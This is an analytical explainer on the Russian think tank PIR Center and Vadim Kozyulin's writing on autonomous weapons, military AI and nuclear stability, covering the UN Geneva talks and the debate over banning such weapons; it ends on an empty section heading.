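# The PIR Center on military AI and autonomous weapons, 2017 to 2023

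## What is the PIR Center, and how did it come to work on autonomous weapons?

The PIR Center is a Moscow think tank that works on nuclear nonproliferation and international security. In the mid-2010s it added a programme on new military technology, and between 2017 and 2023 it published a small amount of work on autonomous weapons and military artificial intelligence (AI). Vadim Kozyulin, who directed the programme, produced most of this work. He was a former Foreign Ministry employee and a specialist in the arms trade. During those years, governments met at the United Nations in Geneva to discuss what, if anything, to do about weapons that choose their own targets.

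### The weapons and the law

Diplomats call these weapons lethal autonomous weapons systems, or LAWS. The term usually means weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. It would cover a drone that searched an area, picked out a vehicle and struck it without anyone approving the strike, but not an armed drone whose remote pilot decides when to fire.

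States disagree on the exact definition of autonomous weapons. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) found that several years of expert talks had produced no generally agreed definition. The wording matters because a treaty restricts only what its definition covers. At a meeting in Geneva in April 2016, Switzerland proposed to count any system that can carry out tasks governed by the law of war "in partial or full replacement of a human" (Wareham, 2016, *Report on Activities*). That would include systems whose operators still do part of the work.

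Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch defined autonomous weapons more narrowly. She coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations that wants a ban. In a talk to the PIR Center that September, *Presentation to PIR Center Conference on Emerging Technologies* (2016), she described armed drones, sentry robots and loitering munitions (which circle over an area until they find a target) as precursors, because a person still approves or supervises their attacks. In her view, a weapon is fully autonomous only if it removes that person altogether. At the April meeting, at least sixteen states, including Russia and the United States, had affirmed that no LAWS existed yet.

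Much of the argument in Geneva was about "meaningful human control", the idea that a person must keep real control over decisions to use force. The phrase's meaning is also disputed. The United States preferred "appropriate levels of human judgment", and Michael Biontino, the German chairman of the 2016 meeting, used "appropriate human involvement" as a compromise, which Wareham called awkward.

International humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict, already applies to autonomous weapons. It requires those who fight to tell combatants from civilians and to forgo attacks that would do disproportionate civilian harm. A 1977 additional protocol to the Geneva Conventions also requires its parties to review the legality of new weapons before adopting them. In 2016, Australia, the Netherlands and Turkey thought these rules were enough, while fourteen states wanted a ban.

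The forum for this dispute was the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty of 1980. States add protocols to the CCW, each of which bans or restricts a particular kind of weapon. One protocol bans blinding lasers and another deals with explosive remnants of war, and SIPRI cited both as proof that the treaty can keep up with technology when governments want it to. By 2016 the CCW had 123 parties, including all five permanent members of the Security Council, so the states most likely to build autonomous weapons were taking part. But its members look for consensus, which gives reluctant states a good deal of power. When CCW states adopted only a weak protocol on landmines in 1996, Canada took the matter outside the CCW, and a separate treaty followed in 1997. Norway later did the same for cluster munitions.

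### From informal meetings to the GGE

Governments first discussed autonomous weapons together in May 2013, at the UN Human Rights Council. Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, had recommended that each state adopt a moratorium. That November, the CCW's members agreed by consensus to take up the question, less than a year after the Campaign's founding (Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, 2016).

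Three informal meetings of experts followed. The first, on 13–16 May 2014, drew 87 states; the second, on 13–17 April 2015, drew 90; and the third, on 11–15 April 2016, drew 94. Invited specialists gave presentations, diplomats commented, and the chairman wrote a non-binding report in his personal capacity.

The third meeting's mandate, reproduced by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), newly allowed participants to agree on recommendations for the CCW's Fifth Review Conference, due that December. Biontino went through four drafts before they agreed. Under the agreed text, states "may decide to establish" an open-ended Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which any interested state may attend. Unlike an informal meeting, a GGE works in the official UN languages and raises expectations of a concrete result. Russia let the recommendations through but called more formal talks "premature",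 and repeated the word at a preparatory meeting in August.

The Review Conference set up the group anyway. Its decision, quoted in the United Nations' *Final report* (2017), gave the GGE ten days in 2017, though many delegations in April had favoured about six weeks spread over two years. The first session ran from 13 to 17 November 2017, and 86 countries took part, according to Teicher's *Nations debate autonomous weapons systems* (2025).

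### The center and its publications

Nonproliferation, the effort to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, was the PIR Center's priority from its first days, Kozyulin wrote in *PIR-25*, an essay for its 25th anniversary. Its work on autonomous weapons came later. One of its programmes was called "Russia and Nuclear Nonproliferation", and one of its bulletins was called *Yaderny Kontrol* ("Nuclear Control").

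From 1994 to 2016 the center published a journal, which by the end was called *Security Index*. A series of papers then took the name. The editors' note to Kozyulin (2019), in *Искусственный интеллект в военной сфере* ("Artificial Intelligence in the Military Sphere"), describes the series as a mix of reports, analytical articles, commentaries and interviews, meant to offer concrete, realistic solutions. A yearbook later used the title too. It included PIR Center's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems in the Context of Multinational Disarmament*, a chapter on the Geneva talks.

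The journal closed just before the GGE opened, and from 2017 to 2023 the center published its writing on autonomous weapons as short pieces in the paper series and on its website. Kozyulin's 2019 paper, the third in the series that year, is a few pages long, and the center sent it to subscribers in an email newsletter. He also wrote in English for outside sites such as Modern Diplomacy, where his subjects included LAWS, hypersonic weapons and American military strategy.

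Some of the center's staff had studied or worked at MGIMO University and the Diplomatic Academy, which both belonged to the Russian Foreign Ministry. Kozyulin took his degree at MGIMO in 1990 and later worked at the academy. Andrey Baklitskiy, who directed the center's nonproliferation programme and edited *Yaderny Kontrol*, also held research posts at both institutions, according to a biography from the Deep Cuts Commission, a group of arms control experts. These ties explain how the center could know the ministry's views, but they are much weaker evidence about who decided what the center would argue.

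### Vadim Kozyulin

After MGIMO, Kozyulin worked in the Soviet and then the Russian Foreign Ministry, and later for the newspaper *Moscow News*. He also represented Kazspetsexport, a Kazakh state arms exporter, in Russia. He joined the PIR Center in 1994. From 2000 to 2002 he studied the management of "military-technical cooperation", the Russian term for the arms trade and related activities, at the Russian Foreign Trade Academy. He wrote his dissertation on how that cooperation affects stability in Central Asia.

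So he came to autonomous weapons from the arms trade and regional security, not from computing or law. The shift was still recent in 2019, when the biography attached to his paper on military AI gave his research interests as Russia's arms cooperation with other countries and stability in Central Asia and Afghanistan. It also mentions close working ties with arms exporters in the former Soviet states and beyond, which may be relevant to readers of his views on weapons regulation. A later PIR Center profile adds military AI to his research interests.

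By 2019 he was director of the center's project on emerging technologies and global security, a member of the center's council and a professor at the Academy of Military Sciences. He sat on a council of experts that advises the State Duma, the lower house of the Russian parliament, on IHL. He also belonged to the International Panel on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons (iPRAW), an international group of researchers. He wrote in the PIR Center anniversary essay that he was its only representative from Russia. Foreign specialists who wanted a Russian view from outside the official delegation had few other people to ask, and he could bring their arguments back to Russia.

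According to the center's profile, he was on its staff until 2021 and a consultant from then on. The programme for an International Committee of the Red Cross round table on 9 December 2021, ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Military Application of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), lists him as both a PIR Center consultant and the head of a research center at the Foreign Ministry's Diplomatic Academy. The move therefore came before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. He wrote as a think tank employee through 2020, but was running the Diplomatic Academy center when he spoke at a PIR Center seminar in March 2022.

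### Geneva and Moscow in 2016

In his brief account of how the programme began, Kozyulin wrote that autonomous robots, AI and hypersonic devices were spreading and that the center was one of the first to notice. That may be fair for Russia, but the center was not early by international standards. Human Rights Watch had published its first report on the subject in November 2012, and 67 countries had stated views on LAWS by the time the center appeared in the UN's papers.

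That appearance came in April 2016, at the third informal meeting. The programme from UNODA (2016) lists "Vadim Kozyulin, PIR Center, Russia" among four speakers in the security session on the afternoon of 14 April. The other three were Jayantha Dhanapala, president of the Pugwash Conferences (a long-standing movement of scientists for disarmament), Denise Garcia of Northeastern University and Eneken Tikk-Ringas of the International Institute for Strategic Studies. Kozyulin warned of arms races and rising military budgets, then described how an autonomous weapon might fail, from lost communications and jamming to design faults and hacking. Little discussion followed. China asked a question, Pakistan made a statement, and Wareham recorded no comment from Russia.

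The one document under the center's name in the UN's files on LAWS very probably comes from this talk. UNODA's document list for the April 2016 meeting includes it but has no separate entry for Kozyulin, and the list also files Dhanapala's contribution under an organization, Pugwash. The document was not a submission to the GGE, which did not yet exist. It was not a Russian government document either, since Biontino had invited the speakers as individual experts.

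Five months later, on 29 September 2016, the center held an international conference in Moscow titled "Emerging Technologies and Global Security: An Agenda for the 21st Century", and it invited the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots to speak. The timing was good, because the Review Conference was less than three months away and the creation of a GGE was still undecided. Wareham, the campaign's chief organiser, explained the state of the talks and argued for a ban. She also told the Moscow audience that Russia had "cast a shadow" over an apparent consensus by calling the group premature. The center published her text on its website as *Draft Presentation on LAWS at the PIR Center International Conference* (2016), though inviting her did not mean that it endorsed a ban.

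There is less evidence of the center's presence in Geneva after the formal talks began. The United Nations' *List of participants* (2019) for that year's two GGE sessions does not include it. Russia sent officials from its ministries of foreign affairs, defence, and industry and trade, and one person each from the arms-export service, a research foundation and a university. Kozyulin was not in that delegation or in iPRAW's delegation of four. Other think tanks did attend, including SIPRI and the Center for a New American Security. The list covers only 2019, so Kozyulin may have attended in another year.

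Kozyulin also reached the same people by contributing a discussion paper to a series of discussions on the militarization of AI, held by UNODA and two American research organisations, the Stanley Center and the Stimson Center. Other papers came from Paul Scharre, an American specialist on autonomous weapons, and from the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association. A more recent profile, PIR Center's *Vadim Kozyulin*, also lists the Dartmouth dialogue, an unofficial Russian-American channel, and a round table on AI at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research.

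Dated events on autonomous weapons and military AI at which the center was host or Kozyulin was a participant include:

- 14 April 2016, Geneva: Kozyulin's talk at the third informal CCW meeting.
- 29 September 2016, Moscow: the center's conference on emerging technologies.
- 31 May 2019: a seminar that the PIR Center held with the Institute of Contemporary International Studies.
- 9 December 2021: the Red Cross round table.
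- 24 March 2022: a seminar on IHL and the regulation of LAWS, the subject of PIR Center's *International Humanitarian Law And International Regulation Of The Laws Were Discussed* (2022).
- 2 April 2026: a seminar on military AI, held jointly with MGIMO, at which Kozyulin gave the main talk. PIR Center (2026) introduced him as a consultant and a member of its executive board.

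## What dangers did Kozyulin see in military AI?

Kozyulin thought military AI could do harm in three ways. People could lose control over the use of weapons, the nuclear balance could become less stable, and militaries could gradually hand their command and intelligence work to machines. He called the third danger C3ISR outsourcing, after the abbreviation for command, control, communications, intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance.

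He gave this list at the May 2019 seminar with the Diplomatic Academy. Russian diplomats and Red Cross staff were in the audience, according to PIR Center's *Autonomous Systems At The Battlefield* (2019). He explained his reasoning in two papers that year, his Russian-language *Security Index* paper and his discussion paper for the UN workshop, which was published as the Russian perspective in UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *The Militarization of Artificial Intelligence* (2019).

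In the *Security Index* paper, Kozyulin complained that the public had noticed only the loss of control over weapons, the one danger that governments were discussing at the CCW. His complaint had some basis. Participants in the UN workshop agreed that autonomous weapons get popular attention because people can easily picture them, and that discussion of other military uses of AI was underdeveloped. But specialists were considering those other uses, which were the subject of the workshop.

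### Control over weapons

Kozyulin's main worry at the seminar was that neural networks would probably never be able to explain their decisions. If nobody can reconstruct why a program picked a target, the officer who answers for the strike has no good way to judge whether to trust the program. The other speaker, Dustin Lewis of Harvard Law School, proposed 16 elements and properties that governments could consider when they review the legality of weapons with AI.

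In the UN paper, Kozyulin wrote that Russian arms makers treated problems such as drone swarming as technical tasks and ignored the moral side. He added that rivalry with other states gave the military a reason to put off moral questions, and that Russian civil society paid little attention to the debate in Geneva.

### How AI could weaken nuclear deterrence

Kozyulin thought AI could damage both strategic stability and arms race stability. He took his definition of strategic stability from a Soviet-American statement of June 1990, which described it as a situation where neither side has a serious opportunity or incentive to strike first with nuclear weapons, even in a crisis. Arms race stability depends on whether states have reasons to build up their arsenals.

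Deterrence requires each side to believe that the other could hit back after a surprise attack. Missile submarines provide much of that assurance because they are hard to find. Kozyulin gave Sea Hunter, an uncrewed US Navy ship that can search for submarines, as an example of what might change this. According to slides he showed in April 2026, it costs a tenth as much to build as a crewed ship and a fortieth as much to run, and it can stay at sea for 90 days. At those prices, a navy could in principle have a drone follow every enemy submarine. The submarines' owner could no longer count on them to survive, and in a crisis would have a reason to fire their missiles before losing them.

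This is his clearest explanation of how a danger could arise, but few of the drones exist so far. According to the same slides, the United States planned to have nine Orcas, which are large underwater drones. Nine drones could not follow many submarines, and they would have to find them first. Jennifer Spindel, who wrote the introduction to the UN volume, pointed out that merely believing submarines can be found is dangerous. A government that wrongly thinks its submarines are visible has the same motive to fire early.

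Missile defense could weaken Russian retaliation, because a shield too small to stop a full attack might still stop the few missiles that survived an American first strike. Kozyulin noted that the American Aegis system already automates targeting and launch, and he thought AI could improve interception by linking satellites, radars and command systems. The Russian military had repeatedly said that American defenses did not threaten its nuclear forces, but Kozyulin wrote that doubts grew as the Americans added interceptors, and that Russia had responded by speeding up work on new weapons, mainly hypersonic missiles. He expected this contest between automated attack and automated defense to undermine stability further.

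His third mechanism involved small, accurate nuclear weapons such as the American B61-12 bomb. If AI improved targeting and coordination, he argued, a few low-yield strikes could destroy the command posts, communications and space-monitoring systems that a state needs to retaliate. An attacker might find this more tempting than a strike with large warheads, and the victim might be unable to respond even if its missiles survived. Kozyulin did not explain how AI would improve targeting and coordination, although his argument depends heavily on that assumption.

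### When the human becomes the brake

C3ISR outsourcing starts when software takes over collecting and sorting intelligence because analysts have too much of it, and few people would object to that. Next, the software drafts possible responses for a commander, who by now sees the situation largely through its summaries. Meanwhile, faster weapons leave less time to assess an attack, and every human check uses up some of that time. At some stage, Kozyulin wrote in the *Security Index* paper, the human becomes "a hindrance, a brake", and the decision passes to the machine as well.

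In the UN paper, Kozyulin wrote that the transfer of strategic decisions to AI might be "a purely technical unwitting one" and not a military or political decision. He observed that no politician or officer would admit that AI makes such decisions. But a headquarters that approves every AI recommendation because it has no time to question any of them has, in practice, let the AI decide.

As evidence, Kozyulin pointed to the National Defense Operations Center in Moscow, which opened in 2014. Its system monitors open sources, uses simulation to forecast world events and automatically prepares recommendations. He also mentioned an American proposal for an automatic nuclear launch system like the Soviet Perimeter, known in the West as Dead Hand. The Moscow center is the better example of the drift he described, because a government that built a new Dead Hand would be delegating the decision deliberately.

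In his paper for the UN volume, Paul Scharre used financial markets to show the dangers of machine speed. In May 2010, trading algorithms helped drive the US stock market down nearly 10 percent within minutes. Regulators responded with circuit breakers that halt trading when prices move too fast. No equivalent authority can halt a war, so Scharre thought militaries would have to build in their own limits.

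Kozyulin cited Vasily Burenok, president of the Russian Academy of Missile and Artillery Sciences, who thought it almost impossible to write algorithms for every combat scenario and would have let AI only prepare information for commanders. CNAS's *Russian Military Debates AI Development and Use* (2023) likewise describes a Defense Ministry that treats AI as a decision-making tool and keeps a human in the loop. This is only partly reassuring, since Kozyulin argued that tools for preparing decisions end up making them.

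A better objection is that AI could also give people more time. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm because five seemed too few for a real attack. Spindel suggested that an AI system might have flagged the same oddity for a human to investigate. It might also have missed it, because there is very little real data on nuclear attacks to train it on. Kozyulin wrote little in his 2019 papers about the possibility that AI could give people more time.

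By April 2026 he thought the transfer was well under way. He told the PIR Center seminar that month that people were already carrying out commands from AI. His slides included the case of Lavender, an Israeli program that, by his account, gave almost every resident of Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for the likelihood of being a militant.

### The technological dictate

Kozyulin called the pressure behind all this the "technological dictate", meaning that militaries have to adopt new technologies as they appear. PIR Center (2019) rendered the phrase in English as "Technological Predominance or Technological Dictatorship". His examples included lasers, hypersonic flight, 5G and cyborg insects. In the 2026 slides he traced the idea back to the railways, the telegraph and conscription. These made possible Germany's Schlieffen Plan for a short war of encirclement, and he presented them as part of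 what led to the First World War.

This is too strong as a general law. Kozyulin's own history of Russian robotics includes a program that produced prototypes and then stalled, so militaries can evidently fail to adopt a technology for years. The weaker claim that states find it hard to hold back when they think their rivals won't is easier to defend.

Kozyulin did not think that winning the military AI race would bring the leading states the security they hoped for. He thought it very unlikely that any of them would gain a monopoly like the one the United States had on nuclear weapons in 1945. Even a weak state or group could now do enormous damage, for example through cyber operations. He also thought the race would make the world less predictable and use up money that could be spent on poverty, migration or the environment.

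Yet in the UN paper he wrote that Russia "cannot afford to save on military AI", because saving money now could lead to a catastrophic strategic loss later. To support this, he quoted Marc Benioff, head of the software company Salesforce, who predicted that countries without the best AI would be weaker and poorer. Benioff is an unreliable source on how much AI countries need, because his company sells it.

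The two positions are compatible. If leading doesn't make a state safe but falling behind makes it less safe, every state has a reason to keep competing, even if all of them would prefer to stop. Kozyulin came close to saying this in the *Security Index* paper. He wrote that Russia lacked the money for an arms race and its leaders wanted to avoid one, but that circumstances might force it to take part, and that a country that fell behind might stay behind forever.

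Kozyulin also warned about "asymmetric" responses. He argued that a state that cannot match its rival's technology looks for another, more destructive way to protect itself. His main example was Poseidon, a Russian nuclear-powered underwater drone that he wrote could carry a thermonuclear cobalt bomb of up to 100 megatons against ports and coastal cities. He also cited a Russian ballistic missile designed to sit on the ocean floor. He discussed both weapons under a heading that called asymmetric response a refuge for laggards.

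But if a country that lags in AI can protect itself with a weapon like Poseidon, then falling behind need not be a catastrophe, and Russia could spend less on AI after all. Kozyulin could have answered that such weapons protect their owner only by making everyone else less safe, so it would be better for Russia to keep up, but he never quite made that argument.

### Robots and roubles

The UN paper also describes what Russia was building. Kozyulin wrote that until about 2017 the Russian military talked about robotics, not AI. It divided combat robots into three generations: remotely controlled machines for orderly surroundings, machines that adapt to changing surroundings, and "smart" robots with AI control, which existed only as laboratory models. The Defense Ministry began a robotics program in 2000 and built and tested experimental ground robots, but it suspended the research before engineering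 them for service. A second program followed in September 2015, along with a General Staff plan for about 30 percent of military equipment to be remotely controlled by 2025.

Kozyulin reported that goal without saying whether he believed in it. His source was a 2018 article in the newspaper *Nasha Versiya*, which reported in its headline that the ministry was spending money on combat robots without success. The deadline has now passed, and whether Russia met the goal depends on what counts as equipment. Russian forces have used small remotely piloted drones in huge numbers in the war in Ukraine, and if each one counts, Russia may well have passed 30 percent. It almost certainly has not if the goal meant tanks, artillery and aircraft. Kozyulin left the figure out of his 2026 slides and listed the Uran-9, a tracked Russian combat robot, only as a "precursor" of autonomous weapons.

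His description of the Lancet, a loitering munition that the Kalashnikov group unveiled in 2019, should be read with similar care. He wrote that such drones can "independently detect and attack targets", but then cited Kalashnikov's own media site, which by his account said the weapon can independently acquire an *assigned* target. If a person assigns the target, the Lancet does not choose whom to attack and falls outside the usual meaning of LAWS. He was more cautious in the 2026 slides, where he defined a loitering munition as a guided weapon and described Kalashnikov's Soratnik ground robot as semi-autonomous. In 2019 he had discussed the Soratnik as an example of machines that reach independent decisions.

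Another of his examples seems to have been mistranslated. The UN paper reports that Russian air defense became twice as effective when it worked with "early warning systems", and presents this as an AI success. The article he cited was about electronic warfare battalions, which jam enemy signals, and his slides also attribute the result to electronic warfare. Neither version shows that AI was responsible.

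The spending figures are the weakest part of the UN paper. Kozyulin wrote that Russia spent 687 million roubles, about $11 million, on military research and development in 2016, while the United States spent $69.04 billion in 2019. Taken literally, these figures mean that the United States outspent Russia by more than 6,000 to one. The *Security Index* paper gives the American figure as almost $90 billion.

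The Russian number came from the government's voluntary report to the UN, which does not indicate actual research spending. In the previous year's report, published by the United Nations (2016), Russia left the research line blank and put 1.06 trillion roubles, over a third of its total, under "Others". Much of the detail was secret. The Swedish Institute of International Affairs (2024) cites research showing that the classified share of Russia's national defense budget rose from 45 to 70 percent between 2011 and 2016.

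A far larger figure was already public. Nikolsky (2018), in *Not Just Money*, put Russian military research at 311.2 billion roubles for 2016, about 450 times the number in the UN return. He credited a newspaper article from 2014, so this was probably a plan rather than the final amount. At the 2016 exchange rate it comes to about $4.6 billion, which would reduce the American lead to roughly fifteen to one. Money also buys more in Russia. SIPRI put Russia's whole military budget for 2019 at $65.1 billion at market exchange rates but at $166 billion after adjusting for this. The United States was still far ahead, as Kozyulin said, but by much less than he claimed. Kozyulin acknowledged in the paper that Russia kept some of its spending secret, yet the 687 million roubles were still in his slides in 2026.

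He also based an argument on drops in military spending, which he put at 19 percent in 2017 and 3.5 percent in 2018. The 2017 drop was partly due to a one-time payment of old debts to arms makers that had inflated spending in 2016. Spending rose again in 2019, and the full-scale war in Ukraine later made the argument obsolete. SIPRI (2026) again describes planned reductions, but now from a wartime level.

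### Could transparency work for software?

Kozyulin's two papers end with different remedies. In the *Security Index* paper, he wrote that no existing forum could stop the technological dictate and that the world needed a leader to take up the cause. He saw the United States as the natural candidate but thought it unlikely to take the role, and he wondered whether Europe might. His model was Jawaharlal Nehru, who in 1954 called for an end to nuclear tests, when India had no nuclear weapons. A treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water followed in 1963.

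The UN paper is more practical and proposes that states first agree on what "military AI" means. Kozyulin suggested that it is an improvement to known weapons, not a new type of weapon, which would let governments apply familiar arms control measures to it. They could publish data on new unmanned land, air, sea and underwater systems. The precedent was the Vienna Document, under which European and North American states exchange information about their main weapons and their plans to deploy them. States could also share data on demonstrations of new remote-controlled and autonomous weapons, and give advance notice of certain military activities.

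Such measures would be most useful for strategic stability. If the United States declared how many submarine-hunting drones it had, Russian planners would have less need to guess. Russia would presumably have to declare Poseidon in return, since it is also an unmanned underwater system.

They would do less for human control over weapons. Scharre pointed out in the UN volume that states cannot observe each other's software as they can ships or missiles. Two drones that look identical may run different programs, one that waits for an operator's approval and one that does not, and an update can quickly turn the first into the second. A demonstration would show only how a weapon behaved that day. The 1963 test ban was easier to verify because countries could detect many nuclear explosions from far away. Scharre still expected that states might find ways to verify limits on some uses of AI.

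The proposals do almost nothing to address C3ISR outsourcing. A state could not list a program that ranks threats inside a headquarters in a data exchange, as it could a vehicle, and a government cannot give notice of a transfer of authority that it has not noticed. At a seminar in April 2026, Kozyulin was still urging states to keep human control over command, intelligence and logistics systems. His slides from the seminar list a lack of trust and the "impossibility of verification" among the obstacles to banning autonomous weapons. Both would also make it harder to check whether states had followed his advice.

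## Did Kozyulin want autonomous weapons banned?

No, Kozyulin said at the PIR Center's seminar of 24 March 2022 that banning autonomous weapons, or restricting their development, did not seem feasible. He also said that the weapons could follow IHL no worse than people do, and perhaps better, and that the real reason to consider limiting them was human dignity. The PIR Center's account gives these claims in a few lines. Kozyulin's slides from April 2026 repeat the ones about feasibility and IHL and contain more of the reasoning.

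### Why he thought a ban was impossible

Kozyulin had doubted for years that a ban was possible. *Man against Machine*, Anastasiya Lipova's 2021 review of Russian and Western writing on LAWS, cites an article he wrote in 2018. He argued that a full ban would be extremely hard because states disagreed about what an autonomous weapon is, and even about what counts as a weapon. Besides mistrust and the problem of verification, his 2026 slides listed limited radio communications and electronic warfare as obstacles.

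The two radio problems presumably explain why militaries want autonomous weapons. An enemy can jam the link between a remotely piloted drone and its operator, but a drone that can find and attack a target by itself keeps working without the link. A state that gave up autonomy might therefore lose the use of its drones when it most needed them.

Wareham had answered some of these objections in Moscow in 2016. She argued that negotiators settle definitions last, after deciding whether to ban or restrict a weapon, so disagreement over terms need not hold up a treaty. She also suggested that a treaty could require meaningful human control over each attack, which would make fully autonomous weapons illegal without anyone having to list them.

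Her clearest precedent was the CCW's ban on blinding lasers, which states negotiated in less than two years, before the weapons were in use. She also cited the bans on biological and chemical weapons, landmines and cluster munitions. Governments had objected to all these weapons partly because nobody could control whom they killed.

The laser precedent is weaker than it looks, because a blinding laser has one narrow purpose and militaries lost little by giving it up, whereas autonomy could be useful in almost any weapon. The treaties on landmines and cluster munitions went ahead without Russia, China or the United States. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is a better test of Kozyulin's argument, because it has no verification system. Governments joined it anyway, so they can evidently agree to a ban they cannot verify. But the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge biological weapons program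 after joining.

Whether a ban is feasible also depends on the states that oppose it. *Banning Autonomous Weapons*, an article that argues for a ban, describes China, Russia and the United States as working together to prevent one. A Russian specialist who calls a ban impossible is therefore partly describing his own government's choice to oppose it.

His forecast has held up fairly well so far. In 2016, fourteen states wanted a ban. By June 2025, at least 120 supported negotiating some kind of new law, Wareham told UN News (2025). But another campaigner told UN News that governments were not "anywhere close to negotiating a text".

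His case against restrictions is weaker than his case against a ban. In *Beyond Deadlock*, Maciej Zając (2022) agreed that efforts to ban the weapons had failed, but proposed rules that allow for military necessity and so might win broad support. For example, a limit on where or for how long a drone may search for targets would still leave a military with a drone that works despite jamming. States would still have trouble checking each other's compliance, but they would give up much less than under a ban.

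### Machines and the laws of war

The idea that machines could fight more lawfully than people was not new. Lipova notes that Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, argued in 2010 that AI would make war more humane. The usual reasoning is that a machine does not panic, get tired or want revenge.

In his slides, Kozyulin tries to show how this could work by turning each rule of IHL into technical tasks. To tell soldiers from civilians, a weapon needs a library of images and software that recognizes patterns. To take precautions, it has to estimate the risk to civilians and have information about their needs. To judge whether civilian harm would be disproportionate, it must be able to assess military advantage and have enough computing power.

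The first task is plausible for tanks, which can be recognized by their appearance. It is harder for a soldier trying to surrender or a farmer carrying a rifle, because how the law treats them depends on what they are doing, not only on how they look. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology whom Lipova cites, argued in 2016 that machines lacked the understanding of a situation that this requires and would not gain it in the foreseeable future. AI has since become far better at interpreting images, so her forecast is less certain than it was.

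Proportionality is a different kind of problem. Requiring a weapon to have the "ability to assess military advantage" does not settle how to weigh that advantage against civilian deaths. There is no agreed way to compare a destroyed command post with a dead civilian, so a person has to choose one. According to Kozyulin's slide on Lavender, the Israeli targeting program, the military's software permitted the deaths of up to 15 or 20 civilians if a strike killed at least one Hamas militant. Lavender recommends targets and is not itself a weapon, but an autonomous weapon would also need some such limit, and applying a bad limit perfectly would not protect anyone.

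Kozyulin also cited recent wars, saying in 2022 that "practice has shown" that LAWS do not lead to violations of IHL, and that all recorded violations in recent decades involved twentieth-century weapons. The slides use the war in Nagorno-Karabakh as an example. One slide lists weapons that Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and others confirmed had hit civilian sites, including heavy artillery, Grad rockets, cluster munitions and Scud missiles. Another lists the drones in that war, such as the Bayraktar TB2 and the Harop, which he called prototypes of LAWS.

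This comparison does not account for how often each weapon was used. If one in every hundred artillery attacks broke the law, 100,000 attacks would produce about 1,000 violations. A new weapon with the same violation rate, used in only 20 attacks, would have no violations about four times out of five. Even at five times that rate, it would have none more than a third of the time. These numbers are invented, but militaries have fired artillery in nearly every modern war and have hardly used LAWS.

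There may not have been any practice to learn from. At a round table that Kozyulin moderated for the center's journal, Albert Efimov of the Skolkovo Foundation, a Russian technology fund, said it was hard even to imagine robots that could choose their own targets, given the state of AI at the time (PIR Center's *Unrecognized threats of military robots* (2017)). But the computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote in *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2022) that such weapons existed and that some forces were already using them. According to Perišić's *Killed by Robot or Human* (2025), the first use that the UN has reported was in Libya in 2020, so Kozyulin had at most a short record to learn from.

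Another problem with his example is that a crew flies the TB2 drone remotely and decides when it fires. A good record in Nagorno-Karabakh would therefore be evidence for accurate weapons under human control, and a supporter of a ban could cite it just as easily.

The seminar took place exactly one month after Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. According to the PIR Center's account, Kozyulin answered questions about drones in Middle Eastern conflicts and about why Russia had fallen behind in making them. The account does not mention Ukraine, but it is only a summary, so someone may have raised the war. Russian artillery and rockets were then hitting Ukrainian cities. That example would have suited his argument about old weapons, but he would have had to discuss Russian conduct, and earlier that month Russia had made it a crime to spread "false information" about its armed forces.

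His 2026 slides still relied on Nagorno-Karabakh, although the war in Ukraine had by then produced far more evidence about drones. In May 2025 a UN commission of inquiry found that Russian drone operators had murdered civilians in the Kherson region. Even if the claim about twentieth-century weapons was true in 2022, it no longer is. But people were piloting those drones, so Kozyulin could reply that the pilots were the problem.

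### What dignity would rule out

The argument from dignity is that letting a machine decide to kill someone wrongs that person even when the attack is lawful. Wareham told the Moscow conference that it deprives people of their dignity because a machine cannot understand the value of a life or what its loss means. She also appealed to the Martens Clause, the rule that where no treaty applies, people in war remain protected by the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience.

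Kozyulin gave a talk called "Ethical aspects of Autonomous Weapon Systems: A threat to human dignity?" at the Red Cross round table on 9 December 2021. The ICRC's programme lists the title but doesn't include the text, so it is unclear how he answered the question that day. By March he was calling dignity the real reason to consider limits. This made him somewhat unusual in Russia, where, according to Lipova, specialists paid less attention to ethics than their Western colleagues did.

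His emphasis on dignity fits well with his confidence in the machines. If autonomous weapons will comply with the law, the legal objection to them disappears, leaving the moral one. Better sensors cannot remove that objection, because even when the weapon identifies a soldier correctly, a machine still makes the decision to kill him.

The Red Cross had a specific proposal for what dignity required of governments, and one of its officials presented it in the same session as Kozyulin's talk. ICRC (2021) called for a ban on autonomous weapons that are designed or used to apply force against people. The next day, the organization's president, Peter Maurer (2021), recorded a statement, *Autonomous weapon systems raise ethical concerns for society*, in which he also called for a ban on unpredictable systems and strict regulation of the rest. Under these rules, a ship could still use an autonomous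 system to shoot down missiles, but an autonomous drone that attacked infantry would be illegal.

Concern for dignity therefore supports a ban on some autonomous weapons, perhaps the ones that matter most. This conflicts with Kozyulin's view that even restrictions were not feasible. He could resolve the conflict by distinguishing development from use, since the restrictions he reportedly rejected were on development. States could then keep building the weapons while agreeing not to use them against people. The account does not include which limits he had in mind, if any.

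It is harder to justify a total ban by appealing to dignity. Leonard Kahn (2022), a philosopher at Loyola University New Orleans, described several obstacles. People disagree about what dignity is. Supporters of a ban also need to find a feature that all autonomous weapons and no other weapons have, and that always violates dignity. Being unable to understand the value of life isn't unique to autonomous weapons, because artillery shells can't understand it either. Nor is killing without a person choosing the target, because landmines kill whoever steps on them. And an absolute ban seems implausible if limited use of the weapons could serve a good cause. These difficulties favor partial limits over the ban that the Campaign wanted.

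The center later published a view that would make dignity a much weaker argument. Its yearbook chapter, *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems in the Context of Multinational Disarmament* (2024), denies that humanity, public conscience or human rights are sufficient grounds for restricting a weapon. It would require clear evidence that the weapon is too destructive for anyone ever to use in line with IHL. Kozyulin's "real reason" would fail that test, since he thought the weapons could comply with IHL.

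### From 2019 to 2026

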